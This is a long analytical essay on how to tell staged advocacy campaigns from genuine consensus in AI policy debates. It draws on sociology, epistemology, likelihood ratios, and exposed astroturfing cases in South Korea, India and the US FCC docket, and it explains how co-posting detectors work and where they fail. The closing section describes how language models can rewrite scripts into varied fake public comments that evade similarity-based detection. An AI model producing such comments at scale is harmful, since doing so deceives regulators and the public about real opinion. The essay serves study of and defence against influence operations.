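# Telling coordinated advocacy from emergent consensus in AI risk policy debates

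## What would show that a campaign is staged

By autumn 2026, the two sides in the debate over how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is and how strictly governments should regulate it were accusing each other of staging their support. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) called the attacks on people who warn about AI "a concerted messaging campaign" by figures close to the industry. A month later, in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) called the warnings part of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists.

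AI safety advocates campaign for rules, slowdowns or oversight because advanced AI may cause severe harm. AI acceleration advocates campaign for faster development and for lighter or nationally uniform regulation. Effective altruism is a philosophical movement whose followers try to use reason and evidence to work out how to do the most good, and many of them have taken up work on AI risk. Both accusers have a stake in the debate. Johnston founded the Midas Project, which campaigns for tighter oversight of AI companies. Wang wrote for the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper that the technology investor Peter Thiel co-founded.

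Each accusation also has an answer. Johnston grants that the safety side has many well-funded groups, and that some of the safety side's most active critics have no known industry ties. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, had already replied to a related charge, that the warnings serve the AI companies, by pointing out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Alexander is a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong, so he argues from the safety side.

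Coordination is people or groups planning together what to say or do, whether openly or secretly, sincerely or for pay. Astroturfing is narrower: a sponsor directs or pays for a campaign and presents it as the independent action of ordinary people. Emergent consensus is agreement among people who judged the matter largely independently. Most political movements involve some coordination and some independent agreement, so it is easy to accuse one of being staged but hard to settle whether it was.

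### Four questions inside one accusation

Someone who calls a campaign staged may be making four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that people coordinated, that they hid it, that their efforts produced the opinion, and that the opinion is false.

Coordination is often easy to show because nobody hides it. In July 2026 about 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. Wang quotes an acknowledgement that two nonprofits gave the letter organizational support, and also lists the organizers' past jobs, political donations and funders. Such ties make it likely that the organizers moved in the same circles and shared patrons (outside funders, such as foundations, companies or rich individuals, who support a movement without being among those it speaks for). They don't show whether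 any patron asked for the letter or influenced its wording.

Acceleration advocates coordinate in public too. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy, and a Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" under its own name, so the slogan's sponsor was public from the start.

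A planned campaign can still be sincere. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, drew enormous attention. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) called it part of an orchestrated media strategy, though Coxon had denied that it was a marketing stunt. Goertzel, who builds AI systems and has long disagreed with the safety camp, still wrote that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Both descriptions could be right, because people who are afraid of something can plan how to tell others about it.

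It is harder to show whether a campaign produced the opinion. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that hostility to AI seemed to grow after administration officials began attacking effective altruism in unison. A *Politico* poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. So a campaign backed by the White House does not appear to have produced the opinion it wanted. But a single poll cannot show a trend, and there is no way to test whether concern would have grown even faster without the campaign.

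Whether a position is true is the question least connected to the others. Logicians call judging a belief by its origin the "genetic fallacy". Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. Voters can learn something about her from her motive, but nothing about gun control. In Klement's reverse case, the position costs her campaign contributions. Voters might admire her courage, but it would be just as fallacious to conclude that she was right. Similarly, an AI researcher who gives up a fortune in shares to issue a warning has given good evidence of sincerity, but not evidence that the warning is correct.

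Klement thinks the origin of a belief can matter. A belief that comes from a reliable process, such as looking at a nearby object in good light, is probably true for that reason. But an unreliable process, such as consulting a toy magic eight-ball, is right about as often as it is wrong. Learning that a belief came from such a process may show that it is unjustified, but doesn't make it more likely to be false. That would take a process that is wrong much more often than it is right, and Klement thinks these are rare. A paid campaign is normally like the eight-ball, because the sponsor pays for a message that suits its interests, and that message may happen to be true.

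A campaign's origins do undermine one common argument, though. People often reason that a claim is probably true because its truth best explains why so many people believe it. Klement defends this kind of reasoning, but it works only while truth remains the best explanation of the belief. Proof of a sponsor provides a rival explanation, and the argument fails. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI could kill everyone, makes a related point in *The Genetic Fallacy*. People trust a chess computer's move, which they can't check themselves, because they understand the kind of program that produced it. Most people are in the same position with most of AI policy. If someone had paid for every signature on an open letter about AI risk, the letter would stop being evidence of what researchers think, but the risk itself would not change.

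### Why money alone cannot mark a fake

Accusers on both sides rely heavily on funding as evidence. Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026), published in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, traced warnings about AI to organizations that Anthropic's allies support. On the other side, Johnston names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as a funder of some of the political advocacy against regulation. Sociologists worked out half a century ago that such findings prove little.

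Before the 1970s, the leading accounts of protest began with grievance. People suffer, come to share a belief about the cause, and form a movement. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, pointed to a series of studies that had found little or no link between how deprived people were and whether they protested. They proposed treating discontent as plentiful in every society, and organization, which takes money and labor, as the thing that varies. They drew on a problem the economist Mancur Olson had described in 1965. Everyone shares in a movement's gains whether or not they helped, so few people will contribute on their own. Resource mobilization theory, which grew out of this work, is the view that movements rise and fall with their money, staff and organization, and not with grievances alone.

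McCarthy and Zald gave patrons a large part in the theory. They distinguished supporters who would gain directly from a movement's success from "conscience constituents", who give money or time without expecting a direct benefit. One of their hypotheses is that the more spare wealth sympathetic outsiders have, the more organizations will form for a cause, however poor its intended beneficiaries are. A sudden increase in new groups may therefore mean that a sympathizer has become rich, with no change in how many people hold the belief. This makes the number of organizations a bad measure of opinion, whether a movement's supporters or its critics are counting.

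McCarthy and Zald also accepted that "issue entrepreneurs" can define, create and manipulate discontent. Their example was Medicare, the US health insurance program for the elderly. The legislation was already before Congress when the American Medical Association claimed that senior citizens were not complaining about their medical care. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the American labor federation, then organized senior citizens to press for the bill. The organizing came late, from outside and for a tactical purpose, but McCarthy and Zald had no doubt that the elderly needed money for medical care.

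The theory has limits, some of which its creators acknowledged. They called it partial, drew mainly on American cases and mostly ignored organizations of the right. *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, a sociology reading list from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, calls some of the 1977 hypotheses "clearly wrong" and others useful. In a rival version, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, the grassroots supply the critical resources themselves and elite sponsors matter less. In both versions somebody supplies the resources, and lasting movements have a payroll just as front groups do.

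Spending alone does not show that a campaign is staged, because both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on the 2026 US elections, and the industry's critics spent more. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, had spent $72.3 million by early November. Pro-industry committees spent $27.9 million of this, and committees that favor AI safety or a populist opposition to the industry spent $44.4 million. Gage heads a nonprofit on the progressive side of US politics, but the figures come from federal filings.

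A foundation that funds warnings about human extinction hopes for a benefit that everyone would share, while an AI company that funds a campaign against regulation expects a private return. Some critics say the safety side also expects a private return, because strict rules could shut out small competitors, but Alexander rejects this. A private interest is a good reason to look harder at what the money did, but it doesn't show on its own that a campaign is staged.

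### When agreement is evidence

If funding cannot settle whether a campaign is staged, widespread agreement reached without a sponsor may still give some reason to trust a view, depending on why people agree. The philosopher Boaz Miller proposes a test in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013). He asks whether knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement, which requires ruling out three other explanations.

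Experts can agree on a claim without knowing that it is true. They may be right by luck, as when somebody reads the right time off a broken watch. They may share a bias, or the evidence may point everyone the wrong way. Or they may settle on a common position for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. Miller's example of this last case is a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of radiation. The geneticists who drafted it disagreed considerably about safe doses and hid this, partly because they feared physicists would take over their field and partly because they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty. They staged their unanimity even though they were real experts and nobody outside was paying them.

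Miller gives three conditions under which knowledge becomes the best explanation:

- Shared standards. The parties mean the same thing by their terms and accept the same rules of evidence. A United Nations conference on population in Cairo in 1994 reached its consensus, on one scholar's account, largely by leaving phrases such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation. A letter on AI could have this defect if some signatories understood "pacing" as a halt and others as a testing requirement.
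- Varied evidence. Several different kinds of evidence appear to support the conclusion, and the group is not ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- Social diversity. The people who agree differ in background, interests and sources of money.

Miller uses a thought experiment to show that a credible consensus needs diverse researchers as well as varied evidence. Suppose scientists agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and both population studies and chemical analyses of smoke support them. Then it emerges that tobacco companies paid, directly or indirectly, for all of the studies. The evidence is as varied as before, but the funding now explains the consensus better than the truth of the claim does. The consensus would become credible again only if it included researchers without tobacco money.

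Independent people can also be wrong together without any plan. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers, when the cause was bacteria. Miller lists several unrelated reasons the error lasted: the prestige of the scientist who had seemed to refute the bacterial theory, the assumption that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and drug companies' lack of interest in a one-time cure. An investigator looking for a coordinated campaign would have found no real one, but that would not have shown that the doctors were right.

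Miller regards the conditions as matters of degree, and they are hard to meet in debates about AI risk. Much of the argument concerns systems that do not exist yet, so the parties disagree about what would count as evidence.

### Six tests

The sociology and the philosophy together suggest six tests for any campaign, whichever side runs it.

- Sequence: did people hold the belief before the money arrived, or did the money come first?
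- Dependence: how few donors pay for the movement, and what would survive their leaving?
- Message: is the wording or the timing closer than shared news explains?
- Disclosure: did the sponsor hide its part?
- Independence: do people outside the network, with none of its money or friendships at stake, reach the same view?
- Dissent: do funded groups ever contradict their funder?

Alexander applies the sequence test when he cites a 2013 record of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, discussing the danger of superintelligence before either Anthropic or its rival OpenAI existed. This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the worry to sell products. It bears much less on Wang's charge, which concerns what effective altruists later built around the worry. In the Medicare case, the organizing money plainly came before the organized seniors, but the need was genuine, so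 money coming first doesn't prove that a concern is manufactured.

For dependence, Miller uses an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a group blindly follows a guru, its agreement deserves no more credit than the guru's own opinion, however large the group. Ten organizations with one donor may be in that position, or each may hold its own opinions despite the shared funding. Only the dissent test can help distinguish the two cases.

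The best evidence that funders shape what others say comes from outside the AI debate. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018) studied the comments that companies and nonprofits submitted on US federal regulations between 2003 and 2016. Shortly after a company's foundation gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. When recent grantees commented alongside the company, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment. Bertrand and colleagues infer that companies use charitable grants strategically. A company might instead be choosing groups that already agree with it and are about to speak up. Even then, an official who treats the nonprofits as independent voices would be counting the company's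 view twice.

The same study shows why disclosure needs its own test. The grants were legal, tax-exempt and hard to trace, so the officials could be misled without anyone having to lie.

The message test has to rule out a common shock, an event such as a bank failure or an assassination that makes many unconnected people say similar things at the same time. Arguments both for and against AI regulation surged after the September 2026 resignation, and would have done so even without organizers. The test should count only the similarity that the news doesn't explain.

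Genuine agreement among independent people usually includes some dissent. Miller imagines 100 people who are each 95% likely to believe something. The chance that all 100 believe it is about 0.6%, while the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. A network of groups that never departs from its patron's line should therefore arouse some suspicion. But donors pick grantees they like, so a lack of dissent proves little on its own. Public contradiction of a funder is rarer and more informative.

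### How much a piece of evidence should count

None of the tests gives a yes or a no, so it helps to have a way of saying how far a result should move anyone. The likelihood ratio does this. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if there was a campaign than if there was none, and it works on odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds someone gives that a campaign is staged before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds they give afterwards. Suppose someone starts at 1 to 4, a 20% chance. All the probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

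| Evidence | Probability if there was a campaign | Probability if there was none | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a campaign, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group has paid staff and a rich donor | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 21% |
| A burst of posts follows big news | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 24% |
| No burst follows big news | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 8% |
| Unconnected accounts use identical rare phrasing | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 93% |

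The burst of posts is very weak evidence of a campaign. A campaign would very probably have caused one, but the news would probably have caused one anyway. A campaign is less likely to produce the rare phrasing, since it might well vary its wording, but the phrasing is much stronger evidence because it would almost never occur by chance. It raises the odds of a campaign from 1:4 to 50:4. Accusers tend to ask only whether the evidence fits their story, but the second column, which shows how probable the evidence would be without a campaign, affects the result most.

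Weak evidence also lets people keep their existing beliefs. If one reader starts out 5% confident that a campaign is staged and another starts at 50%, the burst of posts moves them to about 6% and 56%, and each can feel confirmed. The identical phrasing then moves them to about 72% and 98%, which leaves them much less to argue about.

If the rare phrase comes from a post that millions of people read, unconnected accounts could easily repeat it. If this raises the probability of seeing the repetition without a campaign from 0.01 to 0.25, the ratio falls from 50 to 2, and the reader who began at 20% moves only to 33%. Readers also can't simply multiply ratios together when the items share a cause. Fifty copies of a slogan from one script count as one piece of evidence, and so do five newspaper stories that rest on the same tax filing.

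Goldman's rule for when agreement deserves weight, which Miller discusses, uses the same kind of comparison as the table. One person's agreement with another supports a claim only to the extent that the agreement is likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule concerns whether the claim is true, while the table concerns whether there is a campaign, so the same fact can have very different ratios in the two. Identical phrasing may multiply the odds of a campaign by 50. But if a sponsor would have paid for those posts whether or not AI was dangerous, the posts are equally likely either way, so the ratio is 1 and the odds that AI is dangerous don't change.

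## Exposed campaigns in South Korea, India and the US net neutrality docket

A likelihood ratio depends on two probabilities, and estimating them for real campaigns requires ground truth, meaning outside proof, such as court records, of who took part. Researchers can then check what traces the accounts involved left online and count how often ordinary people leave the same ones. Exposed campaigns in South Korea, India and the United States allow this to very different degrees.

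### A secret service on Twitter

On December 11, 2012, less than ten days before South Korea's presidential election, an opposition congressman found an agent of the National Intelligence Service (NIS) working in an off-site office and called the police. The agent locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted over 180 files, but the two computers she handed over still led prosecutors to emails listing Twitter accounts, their passwords and the agents who ran them. Agents had been pretending to be ordinary citizens and posting in favor of Park Geun-hye, the ruling party's candidate.

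The court proceedings included 1,008 of the account names. In *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019) treated this list as ground truth because it came from the investigation and did not depend on what the accounts had posted. The list is probably incomplete. Prosecutors strongly suspected another 400 accounts, but the judge would not admit their tweets as evidence.

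The researchers looked for the listed accounts in a 10% sample of Twitter from June to December 2012, which held 75 million tweets from accounts set to Korean. They found 702 of the accounts, with about 195,000 tweets. NIS accounts tweeted in office hours and went quiet at weekends, while ordinary users were busiest in the evenings and at weekends. The NIS accounts kept these hours because, according to court documents, agents met every day to receive their tasks, then went to internet cafes to hide their IP addresses. After the police arrived on December 11, the accounts fell nearly silent, just as other users began to talk more about the election.

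The second difference was repetition. Of about 100,000 tweets that were not retweets, just over half were unique, and different NIS accounts had posted some 45,000 of them more than once. More than half of the repeats came within the same second, over 85% within a minute and almost 99% within ten hours. The agents were using TweetDeck, an application for managing several accounts, or copying and pasting by hand.

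Retweets were weaker evidence of coordination. Only 17% of the NIS retweets were unique, but only 20% of the matching ones were posted within a minute of each other. Strangers who follow the same politician often retweet the same message hours apart, so the overlap is easier to explain without coordination.

Keller and colleagues explain the secret service's carelessness as a principal–agent problem, which arises when someone hires others whose effort is hard to check. Agents reported to a chief officer how many tweets they had sent and followers they had gained. Tweets are easier to count than it is to judge whether a fake citizen is convincing, so the agents worked on the numbers and neglected the disguise. If that explanation is right, other campaigns that hire people should leave similar traces, at least while convincing variety takes a lot of work to produce.

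### Linking accounts that post together

These traces can be turned into a search method. The details vary between research groups, but the steps are much the same:

1. Collect posts with their exact times, and drop accounts that hardly ever post.
2. Choose an action to compare, such as posting the same original text ("co-tweeting"), retweeting the same message ("co-retweeting") or sharing the same link.
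3. Choose a time window, often one minute. Each time two accounts take the same action within the window, add one to the count for that pair.
4. Keep only the pairs whose count passes a threshold, and draw a line between them.
5. Look for clusters of connected accounts and examine what they post, when their owners created them and whether they include known members of a campaign.

The last step matters because a program that stopped at step four would have treated several separate clusters as one conspiracy. When Keller and colleagues ran the co-tweeting search on all the Korean accounts in their sample, dropping pairs that had matched only once, they found a network of 2,001 accounts. Its largest cluster had 730 accounts, only 68 of which were on the court's list, while all 67 accounts in the next largest were on it. Other clusters were bots tweeting about unrelated subjects, or accounts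 sending new users the same request to follow them back.

From three such searches the researchers identified 834 more suspected accounts. They can't be certain the NIS ran them, but the accounts posted during office hours and were created in the same bursts as the known ones. By the time of the study fewer than 10% were still active, compared with 40% of other accounts. That is good evidence of a link, since the NIS shut its accounts down in a hurry after the exposure, but it isn't conclusive. Twitter also suspends commercial spam bots, and a cluster of those would look much the same.

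One of the three searches started from accounts that mostly retweeted known NIS accounts, and it added 204 suspects. The researchers point out that this method has a weakness, because real people persuaded by a campaign will retweet it too. An investigator who counted them as agents would overstate the campaign's size and miss its influence.

Because South Korea could have been a special case, *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on the hidden campaigns that Twitter had exposed and published data on by February 2021. There were 46 campaigns, including the Korean one, and the study focused on the 33 with at least 50,000 tweets. Using a one-minute window, the method linked an average of 74% of the accounts in a campaign to at least one other account in it. For the campaign that Russia's Internet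 Research Agency aimed at Americans, the figure was over 80%, and the same rule flagged only about 1% of comparison users.

For a fair comparison, Schoch and colleagues sampled users in the targeted country who tweeted about as much as the campaign accounts. For a second sample, they also required users to have used the same hashtags in the same period. They then checked a grassroots campaign in which Germans encouraged COVID-19 vaccination by posting personal messages under one hashtag. Its participants coordinated openly to some extent, but they posted the same thing at the same moment no more often than random users did.

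Dividing 80% by 1% gives a likelihood ratio of about 80 for one account in the American case, which is very strong evidence. There are two reasons to treat this figure as an upper limit. First, Twitter may have found the campaigns by looking for simultaneous posts, which would make the test circular. Schoch and colleagues reply that the Korean list came from agents' computers. They add that Twitter released the Iranian accounts in batches months apart, although accounts in different batches had been co-tweeting, which suggests Twitter was not relying on the same signal, at least at the time. Second, the researchers compared each campaign with a group of ordinary users of about the same size, and comparing more accounts creates more chances for two strangers to match by accident.

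### What happens when the threshold moves

Schoch and colleagues chose a one-minute window because earlier work had shown that the results held up under other choices, and they linked two accounts this way only if they shared at least ten retweets. They think any window shorter than a working day is reasonable, since agents seem to get their instructions daily. False positives, or genuine participants wrongly marked as part of a campaign, rose only when they made the window much longer.

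Weber and Neumann (2020), in *Who's in the Gang?*, searched 115,913 tweets about a regional Australian election in 2018 for groups that were boosting messages. Weber also worked for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, so he had a professional interest in finding such groups. Linking accounts that had retweeted the same tweet within 15 minutes of each other connected 8,855 of the 20,563 accounts, or 43%. Nearly all of those links must be coincidental. Weber and Neumann then kept only the clusters with the heaviest links, which left 633 accounts.

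When the window was widened from 15 minutes to a day, the same procedure returned 815 accounts, only 100 of which were among the original 633. The method of picking out clusters mattered just as much. With a 15-minute window, one alternative method returned a single cluster of 1,041 accounts, and another returned 85 accounts, only 36 of which were among the 633. The method has no rule to stop an accuser from trying several settings and publishing the one that flags the most opponents.

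The Australian search is probably so much less stable because it used only retweets, while Schoch and colleagues also used identical original text. They also had lists of campaign members to check their settings against. Such lists usually don't exist for a live political argument, so the fairest practice is to fix the window and the threshold before looking at the data, apply them to both sides, and report the results under other settings.

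Short windows also miss slower campaigns. According to *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* (2023), Chinese and Iranian operations from Twitter's 2019 releases showed little or no near-simultaneous link sharing compared with ordinary activity. Later operations from both countries showed it at levels comparable to an earlier Russian operation. Anyone who treated an empty one-minute search as evidence against coordination would have missed the operations from the 2019 releases.

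A real cluster may also have no one directing it. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (Weber and Neumann, 2021) describes dozens of near-identical tweets, posted after the 2020 US presidential election, in which people announced that they were leaving a partner who had voted for Joe Biden and moving away. The accounts were not automated. The tweets might have been an operation to damage trust in the election or many people joining in a joke, and it was impossible to tell which from the tweets alone.

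### When Congress looks like a troll farm

German vaccination volunteers are easy to tell apart from hired agents. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) set a harder test in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*. They compared ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states with four legitimate groups: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academic and professional security researchers, and random users. For each day and each week, they built six networks, based on retweets, identical tweets, shared retweets, hashtags, mentions and links. They then trained a program on 42 measurements of those networks, such as the number of accounts and the size of the largest cluster.

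The program had an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1 on new activity from campaigns it had already seen. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of campaign activity that raises an alarm. On campaigns it had never seen, the score fell to 0.71. It still caught 88% of the campaign activity, but only 60% of its alarms were correct.

Vargas and colleagues looked at the ten days on which the program most often mistook legitimate activity for a campaign. They traced the errors on three of those days to common shocks: the 2019 State of the Union address, the president's declaration of a national emergency that February, and Remembrance Sunday in Britain. The other seven days had no such explanation and showed rather little activity of any kind.

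Schoch and colleagues object that politicians are the wrong comparison, because staff run many of their accounts, whereas a hidden campaign pretends to be ordinary citizens. They are right when the question is about fake citizens. But much of the AI policy debate takes place between think tanks, companies and advocacy groups, whose press officers work office hours and all respond to the same bill on the same morning. These organizations behave more like Congress than like German vaccination volunteers, so the error rates of Vargas and colleagues are the better guide for studying them.

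They also found that large, closely connected retweet networks, measured over a week with no time limit, pushed the program toward calling a group legitimate. Friends, colleagues and party members often retweet each other, so the fact that people on one side of an argument keep sharing each other's posts is weak evidence that anyone is directing them.

### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

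The precision figure depends on how common campaigns are. When Vargas and colleagues made one group in ten a campaign, where it had been one in four, precision on unseen campaigns dropped from 60% to 28%. (The program also had fewer campaigns to learn from, which accounts for some of the drop.)

Suppose 10,000 accounts are discussing an AI bill, and 1% of them, or 100, belong to a hidden campaign. A detector that catches 90% of campaign accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 90 campaign accounts and 198 of the 9,900 genuine participants. Of the 288 flagged accounts, 69% would be genuine.

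| Share of the 10,000 accounts in a campaign | Campaign accounts flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Chance that a flagged account is in the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |

The detector's likelihood ratio is 45 in every row (90% divided by 2%), and only the prior odds change. The rates that Schoch and colleagues measured give somewhat better results but have the same problem. If 1% of 10,000 accounts belong to a campaign, a detector that catches 74% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 74 campaign accounts and 99 others.

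A flagged account is a reason to look further, and a published list of flagged names would falsely accuse more people of being agents than it correctly identified. A flag is more likely to be correct when investigators start with a group that other evidence already makes suspicious than when they scan a whole debate. Partisans tend to scan the whole debate and then show only the flagged accounts from the opposing side. Looking for clusters of flagged accounts also helps, but false positives can cluster too, for example when all the members of a fan club are flagged together.

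### Scripted tweets from sincere supporters

In India's 2019 general election, correctly detecting that accounts had coordinated would still have left the most important question open. For *Trend Alert* (2021), Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues joined 664 public WhatsApp groups that supported the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and found calls to take part in 75 campaigns. Each message gave a hashtag, a date and a time, and linked to a document with an average of about 60 pre-written tweets.

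In one campaign, a group's 250 members were told to post a slogan praising Prime Minister Narendra Modi at 9 a.m. on March 19. The first tweet appeared at 7:47 and matched the first line of the campaign's script. Its author described himself as a member of the party's social media arm. By 9:05, 68 users had posted almost 500 scripted tweets. At 9:30 the hashtag was trending across India, and it kept trending for eight hours. Only 416 users tweeted from the script, and many of the 46,000 tweets the hashtag gathered by the end of the day came from people who had not used it.

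The other campaigns were also small and effective. On average 141 people copied from the script, yet 69 of the 75 hashtags trended nationally and other media picked up 32. The campaigns were recognizable by their repetition. At least 20% of the original tweets under every one of the 75 hashtags were repeats, while almost none of the hashtags for India's 50 largest cities reached that level. Using this 20% cutoff, Jakesch and colleagues estimated that the same network had manipulated 1,131 other hashtags. When they raised the cutoff to 35%, the estimate fell to 624. Both estimates support their conclusion that there were hundreds, but the exact number depends on the cutoff.

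A text-matching program would have flagged all of this correctly, but it could not have shown who wrote the scripts or whether the participants meant what they posted. The researchers learned who wrote the scripts from WhatsApp and from the official Narendra Modi app, where users could post the tweets for 42 of the 75 campaigns. Jakesch and colleagues found no sign of payment, and most participants joined only one or two campaigns, which is not how paid staff or bots behave. The 3% who joined more than five wrote 21% of the scripted tweets. Of the 50 most active participants, 16 called themselves members of the BJP's social media arm, six were the accounts of senior BJP politicians, and 18 more mentioned a link to the party or to the RSS, a Hindu nationalist volunteer organization.

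Jakesch and colleagues conclude that the campaign resembled astroturfing but differed from it because the support was genuine. They also conclude that it was not a grassroots movement. It was planned from above, but a list of trending topics leads readers to think that many people began talking about something of their own accord, so the public was misled about the campaign's spontaneity and scale. The researchers say they worry about democratic decline in India, and they studied only the BJP's groups, though they saw the rival Congress party using similar scripts.

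Platforms had trouble drawing the same distinction in their rules. Twitter banned coordinated "artificial" amplification but allowed people to coordinate in support of a cause. It suspended workers whom Michael Bloomberg's US presidential campaign had hired to post its messages, but Jakesch and colleagues had seen no significant action against the Indian volunteers by August 2020. An AI advocacy group that emails its members a draft letter to legislators is closer to the Indian case than to the Korean one. If the group signs that email, it also meets the disclosure test.

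### Comments from people who never wrote them

In the South Korean and Indian campaigns, real people at least posted the messages. US agencies must invite and consider public comments before they change a rule, and they keep the comments in a public file called a docket. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that made internet providers treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in 2021 that 18 million of them were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

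Millions of these comments came from a campaign funded by the broadband industry. Fortune (2021) reported that, according to internal documents, the campaign aimed to show "widespread grassroots support" for repeal and so give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover". The industry hired lead generators, companies that normally collect people's details for marketers, and they fabricated the comments. Three of them, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and returned profits, according to *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* in the trade publication Next TV. James's office did not find that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, so they had not broken New York law, but the report criticized them for ignoring red flags.

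The incentives were the same as in the Korean secret service's campaign. A sponsor ordered supportive comments by volume and could count them much more easily than check them, and the contractors delivered the numbers it asked for. A sponsor's money can produce forgeries that the sponsor neither ordered nor knew about.

Fake comments in favor of net neutrality outnumbered those from the industry's campaign against it. Law Street Media's account of the investigation, *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*, put them at 9.3 million, just over half of the total. This finding is more believable because it runs against the political interest of James, a Democrat whose party supported net neutrality. Someone who investigated only the industry would have had solid proof of a staged campaign but a badly wrong picture of the docket.

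Exposing the fake comments doesn't show what the public thought. At most four million comments were genuine, and those came from people who had chosen to write. The fakes on either side don't show how many real people agreed with that side. The proof came from company documents and from investigators with legal powers. Co-posting searches would have been little use, because a fabricated commenter files one comment and has no posting history, no followers and no weekend drop in activity.

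### What a study of AI dockets left out

The most recent study of AI policy dockets shows how easily mass campaigns drop out of the data. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets at ten federal agencies to study what evidence companies, universities, advocacy groups and others gave regulators. They found that businesses cited fewer sources than any group except individuals, and concluded that comments alone give little sign of industry overwhelming regulators with information. The University of Washington team used AI models from Google and Anthropic, which both have a stake in the rules, to help process the text.

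Copies were noise for the researchers' purpose, so they removed exact duplicates and then scored every remaining pair of comments in a docket for similarity. They counted the characters someone would have to insert or delete to turn one comment into the other, divided that count by the combined length of the two, and subtracted the result from one. They treated any pair scoring above 0.90 as near-duplicates. Two comments of 1,000 characters each therefore count as near-duplicates if a writer has replaced fewer than 100 characters, perhaps fifteen words.

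For example, one comment begins "I am an everyday American who works as a skilled artist". Another has the same opening, but its writer owns a small animation business. Both then attack AI companies, in nearly the same words, for training on creators' work without consent or payment. These look like form letters, which an organizer supplies and each sender adapts. Readers can't tell from the text whether the senders were sincere, and an artist who signs a form letter may well be.

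The search found only 47 near-duplicate pairs, but this is weak evidence that mass campaigns are rare in AI dockets, because the researchers had already discarded every comment shorter than two pages. They based that cutoff on earlier work suggesting that short comments rarely contain much substance. It removed 10,452 comments, about three-quarters of the total. Individuals had sent 8,327 of these, and 2,024 of the other 2,125 were form comments, with a median length across the group of 113 words. Nobody reported how many of the 8,327 came from a template, who had written the templates or which side they favored.

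The choice is defensible in a study of citations, and Tran and colleagues point to earlier research in which mass comments had little measurable effect on final rules. But it means the study can't show whether AI safety campaigners or the AI industry flooded the dockets. Measuring that would require keeping the short comments, grouping them by template, tracing each template to its organizer, and asking a sample of the named senders whether they sent the comments.

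### When every copy is different

Searches for copied text only catch campaigns that reuse their wording. Schneier on Security (2021), a blog by the security expert Bruce Schneier, noted that investigators had caught the fake net neutrality comments because the attack was relatively crude, and warned that AI was making it possible to produce "genuine-seeming comments at scale". In their Korean study, Keller and colleagues were somewhat reassured by governments' preference for human staff, which suggested to them that perfect astroturfing bots did not yet exist or were hard to program. Language models have since removed that obstacle, and can now turn one script into thousands of different comments, each from a supposed commenter with a different job, town and grievance.

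Automated rewriting undermines the principal–agent explanation as much as the detectors. Korean agents copied and pasted because writing a fresh message for each fake citizen took effort that nobody rewarded. Organizers in India asked their volunteers to "please alter it a bit", but many posted the script unchanged. A language model can alter each message with almost no human effort. A light rewrite is enough to push two comments below a similarity of 0.90, so a future study that used the threshold of Tran and colleagues would count each rewritten copy as an independent comment.

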